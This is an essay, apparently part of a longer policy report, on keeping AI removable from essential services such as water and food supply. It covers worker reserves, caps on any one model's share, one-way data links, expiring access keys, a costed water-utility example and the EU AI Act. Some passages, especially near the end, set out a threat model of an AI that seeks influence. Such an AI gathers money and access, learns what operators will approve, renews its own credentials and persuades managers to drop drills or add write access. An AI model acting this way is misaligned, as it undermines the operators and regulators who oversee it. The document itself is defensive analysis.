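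Price argues that nobody can reliably predict which jobs AI will replace or when, though he does not assume that AI will fail. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who advised in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. If students and employers act on such predictions too early, society could run short of essential workers. Price wants governments to support training, record keeping and practice in essential occupations to keep a reserve of capable people.

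A reserve could cost much less than a permanent workforce. Paying 100 former water operators $2,000 a week to practise for two weeks a year would cost a state $400,000, while employing them full-time at $100,000 each would cost $10 million. But two weeks may not be enough. Like the pilots in the Boeing simulator, reservists might keep their manual skills better than their judgement, so they would need to practise diagnosing unfamiliar faults as well as operating pumps.

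A reserve of retired workers also shrinks unless newcomers join it, and newcomers need real work to learn from. Legislators may be tempted to cut its budget after several years without an emergency. The states could also have solved their COBOL problem by replacing the old systems before the people who understood them retired.

### Limiting one model's share of a service

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions share models. Regulators could reduce this risk by limiting how much of an essential service runs on any one model. Power grid operators already plan similarly, making sure the grid can survive the loss of its largest single component.

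A suitable limit depends on how well people can cope when the model stops. Suppose one model runs a share s of a region's food deliveries. If it fails, staff can keep a fraction m of those deliveries going by hand, and the other distributors can increase theirs by a fraction r. The region still gets all its food if

s(1 − m) ≤ r(1 − s).

If staff can maintain 60% of the model's deliveries by hand and other distributors can increase theirs by 10%, the model can safely run 20% of all deliveries. If drills in working without AI raise the manual share to 80%, the limit rises to one third, so companies that run such drills can safely use more AI.

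A limit would force some companies to use a model they considered worse. It would also be hard to enforce, because many companies do not disclose which model their products run on. Companies with the most popular model would have good reason to ask for exemptions.

### Restrictions on commanding equipment

On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in industrial sites. It describes a site as a series of layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, controllers and control rooms above them, and office networks at the top. According to the document, the lower layers typically use narrow predictive models, while language models are typically used in offices, possibly with data exported from the plant. A general AI could therefore analyze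 a pump's data without any connection that would let it control the pump.

To preserve this separation, the agencies recommend that plants send data out to an AI instead of giving it lasting access to their networks. Some one-way links have a transmitter at the plant and only a receiver at the other end, so no command can travel back. A read-only setting in software is cheaper, but an administrator can change it in a minute and an attacker may be able to bypass it. Sabin (2026) reports that AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems, which could weaken that protection further.

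The agencies also advise operators to limit how much equipment AI controls without human involvement. They warn that when an AI acts directly, problems can get worse before operators notice. If the AI's results fall below set standards, they recommend that the site return to conventional automation or manual control. They want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. They also advise operators to consider, before installing AI, whether an established tool would do the job.

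CISA and its partners were mainly concerned with safety and security, but most of their advice would also keep AI removable. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, passed it on to utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), but the advice is voluntary.

One part of the advice could weaken people's control. The agencies expect that, as operators gain experience, safety limits can shift from fixed values to software that detects unusual behaviour. Such software may catch subtler faults, but engineers can check a fixed pressure limit much more easily than a program trained to recognise normal behaviour.

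Another way to restrict access is to make it expire. If the digital key that lets an AI send commands stops working after 90 days, somebody has to decide whether the AI still needs it. Access for a finished project then ends by itself. The main risk is that staff forget to renew a key that the AI does need. Equipment should therefore return to its ordinary program rather than stop when a key expires.

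Expiry dates on an AI's access lose most of their value if renewal becomes automatic. Website security certificates expire, for example, but software renews many of them without anyone reconsidering whether they are necessary. When an AI controls pumps, the person who renews its access should have to explain why the AI still needs it.

### A water utility in three stages

Several restrictions could work together, as in this invented example. A water utility spends $1 million a year on electricity for the pumps that fill its storage towers. It wants AI to help find leaks and pump water when electricity is cheap.

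At first, the AI can only read data. Sensors send pressure and flow readings out of the plant over a one-way link, and the AI reports likely leaks and failing pumps. This saves $60,000 a year, while the link costs $5,000. The main risk is that someone could steal the data and learn how the plant works. The utility can remove the AI in less than a day because the pumps do not depend on it.

In the second stage, the AI also proposes pump settings, and an operator decides whether to enter them. This cuts the electricity bill by 8%, or $80,000. But a proposal every 15 minutes would require 96 decisions a day, so the utility asks for one plan each evening, which an operator has time to check. Because operators now get less practice at planning, they plan one day a week without the AI, which gives up a seventh of the saving, or about $11,000. This keeps up the skills they would need to plan every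 day if the utility removed the AI.

In the third stage, the AI changes the settings itself, as long as the water pressure stays within limits engineers chose. It can respond to electricity prices minute by minute, which raises the electricity saving to 12%, or $120,000. The engineers also limit how often the pumps can start, because switching them on and off too quickly can cause pressure surges that burst pipes despite the pressure limits.

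A separate controller that the AI cannot alter enforces these limits. It also keeps the utility's old program, which starts the pumps when a tower is 60% full and stops them at 90%. The old program takes over if the AI stops responding or its access expires. The utility runs the pumps without the AI one day a week, which costs about $17,000 in lost savings. The controller and staff practice cost another $38,000 a year.

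| What the AI can do | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of the restrictions | Net gain | Time needed to remove the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | Less than a day |
| Also propose settings | $140,000 | $16,000 | $124,000 | About a day |
| Also change settings within limits | $180,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | About a day |

The third stage seems to be worth $40,000 a year more than the second if a manager leaves out the cost of the restrictions, but it is worth $4,000 a year less once the utility pays for them. For a larger utility with ten times the savings and the same controller and practice costs, the third stage would be worth about $300,000 a year more than the second.

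The weekly day without the AI does the most to keep the AI easy to remove, because staff practice running the pumps themselves. The limits on pressure and pump starts prevent damage but do not maintain that skill. If the utility dropped the weekly practice and let the old program fall out of date, removing the AI from the third stage could take months.

Some limits don't depend on software. In February 2021, someone at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, or with remote access to it, raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, more than a hundredfold. An operator quickly reversed the change. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably made a mistake. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount would protect people whether a hacker, a careless employee or an AI changed the setting.

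### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act would make some of these restrictions compulsory. It classes an AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must test and document such an AI, and design it to keep records and to let people oversee and stop it. An organisation that uses the AI must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the records for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

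These duties might not cover everything the AI does at the water utility. The Act's introduction gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but an AI that only moved pumping to hours when electricity is cheaper might not count as one unless its failure could endanger people. Food supply is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk AI, but it does not require a utility to practise working without it.

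The duties for AI in infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the duties for other high-risk uses that the Act lists directly. It reported a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

The delay could have a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts AI systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline, but a private utility that installs an AI system in early 2027 might never have to meet the duties for that system.

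### Carnegie's resilience agenda

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations use established methods for adopting risky technology when they bring AI into infrastructure. They think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost.

That is more plausible for large AI companies than for a small-town water utility, which receives none of their investment. Governments could pay for the utility's practice drills, or require AI suppliers to include a tested fallback in the price. If the utility has to pay for both itself, it may delay the work until changing course is expensive.

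*From Code to Concrete*, a separate article by Kolasky, a co-author of the Carnegie paper, calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. A map would help officials see which services depended on the same model or data centre, and stress tests could show whether customers would cope if one failed. Hardening would make accidental failures less likely, but could make an AI harder to shut down deliberately unless its users had fallbacks.

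### Would competition punish restraint?

Restrictions may fail because organisations that accept them lose business to those that don't. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* names competitive pressure as one reason AI is spreading rapidly in essential services. Clinton, who heads the industry group Internet Security Alliance, reports that security chiefs in five infrastructure sectors found AI adoption moving faster than governance in all five.

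Competition varies greatly between services. Most households cannot choose another water company, so a water utility that spends $60,000 on restrictions will not lose customers to a less careful rival, but a food distributor might. A rule that applies to all distributors would keep the careful ones from losing business to the others, though it would still raise costs. Protecting them from foreign competitors would be harder, as would persuading a government to accept restrictions that rival countries reject.

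Private companies make up 80% of US infrastructure owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. They have some commercial reason to keep fallbacks, which also help during cyberattacks and ordinary breakdowns. But customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout or food shortage, so companies left to themselves are likely to spend too little on fallbacks.

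### What restrictions could give up

Restrictions can also prevent AI from making infrastructure safer. An SC Media article about the white paper *The Deferral Trap* argues that delaying AI carries its own risk, because attackers keep improving while defenders gain no experience. A utility that refuses all AI could miss an attack that an AI would have detected.

Reading network data is often enough to detect an attack, so a utility could use AI for detection without giving it write access. But stopping the attack may require acting faster than a person can. Utilities can use AI and still keep the ability to work without it. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, supports both AI defences for industrial equipment and greater resilience when attacks succeed.

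Operators could also let an AI act in only one direction. For example, it might be allowed to close a valve when a water main bursts but need a person's approval to reopen it. This could prevent a flood without giving the AI full control of the supply. But closing the wrong valve could leave a hospital or fire hydrant without water, so engineers would still have to choose which valves it could close.

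In some cases, the restrictions would do more harm than good. If an AI prevented several deaths a year and nobody could find a safe way to limit its access, slightly easier removal in the future would be a poor reason to reject it. It might be better to keep the AI and spend the money on a stronger fallback.

### When people approve everything

Operators can start to approve an AI's plans out of habit, especially when the AI is usually right. An operator who has accepted 1,000 good plans has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. The procedure also encourages approval if refusing a plan requires a written explanation but accepting it takes one click.

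Operators will check more carefully if they have fewer decisions to make. A utility could require their approval only for commands that would be hard to undo or could affect many people, and use fixed limits for the rest. On some days, operators could write their own plan before seeing the AI's, which would show where the two plans differ and help operators keep their skills. This takes staff time, so the utility may stop doing it when it needs to save money. Approval should therefore never be the only restriction on an AI that could cause serious harm.

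### Freely downloadable models

Rules for the developer of an open-weight model cannot limit what users do with it after its release. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can avoid identity checks and remove any limits the developer added.

Restrictions on the organisation using the AI still work with open-weight models. A one-way link blocks incoming commands from any model, and a regulator can require a water utility to hold drills whichever model it uses. These rules do not bind criminals, but they can limit the harm if a criminal's AI breaks into the utility's office network.

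Open weights make it harder to remove every copy of a model, but they can make an organisation less dependent on its supplier. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the company that made it goes bankrupt, and can pay someone else to maintain it.

### Drift and deliberate accumulation

Many of these restrictions could help against both drift and deliberate accumulation. The main exceptions are restrictions on copying, which do little to stop owners from running as many copies as they want.

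| Restriction | Effect on drift | Effect on deliberate accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and checking customers' identities | Small, because owners can still add copies | Makes it harder for an AI to run beyond its owner's control |
| Limiting what agents buy and install | Makes employees consider each new purchase or account | Makes it harder to gather money, machines and access |
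| Second supplier and exit plan | Reduces dependence on one model, but not on AI in general | Helps if the replacement does not share the first model's goals |
| Limiting one model's share of a service | Reduces dependence on that model, even if companies keep adding other AI | Limits what one model could disrupt |
| Drills and retained skills | Help people manage without any AI | Reduce an AI's bargaining power, if it cannot influence the drills |
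| Physical one-way link | Prevents managers from casually adding write access | Blocks direct commands, but not misleading advice |
| Human approval | Weakens as people stop checking | Weakens if the AI learns what people will accept |
| Expiring credentials | Remove access that people have forgotten | Prevent an AI from keeping old access, unless it can renew it |

Drills and retained skills are especially useful against drift because they keep an AI easy to remove without requiring anyone to prove that it is dangerous. Physical limits on commands are more useful against an AI that seeks influence. It cannot hack a connection that does not exist, although it could still persuade a manager to install one.

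Both processes could therefore lead the people who are allowed to relax a restriction to do so. At the water utility, a manager under pressure to save money might cancel the weekly practice, and an AI seeking influence might recommend cancelling it. The utility could guard against both by letting any operator cut the AI's access immediately, but requiring the regulator's approval to expand that access or cancel the practice.
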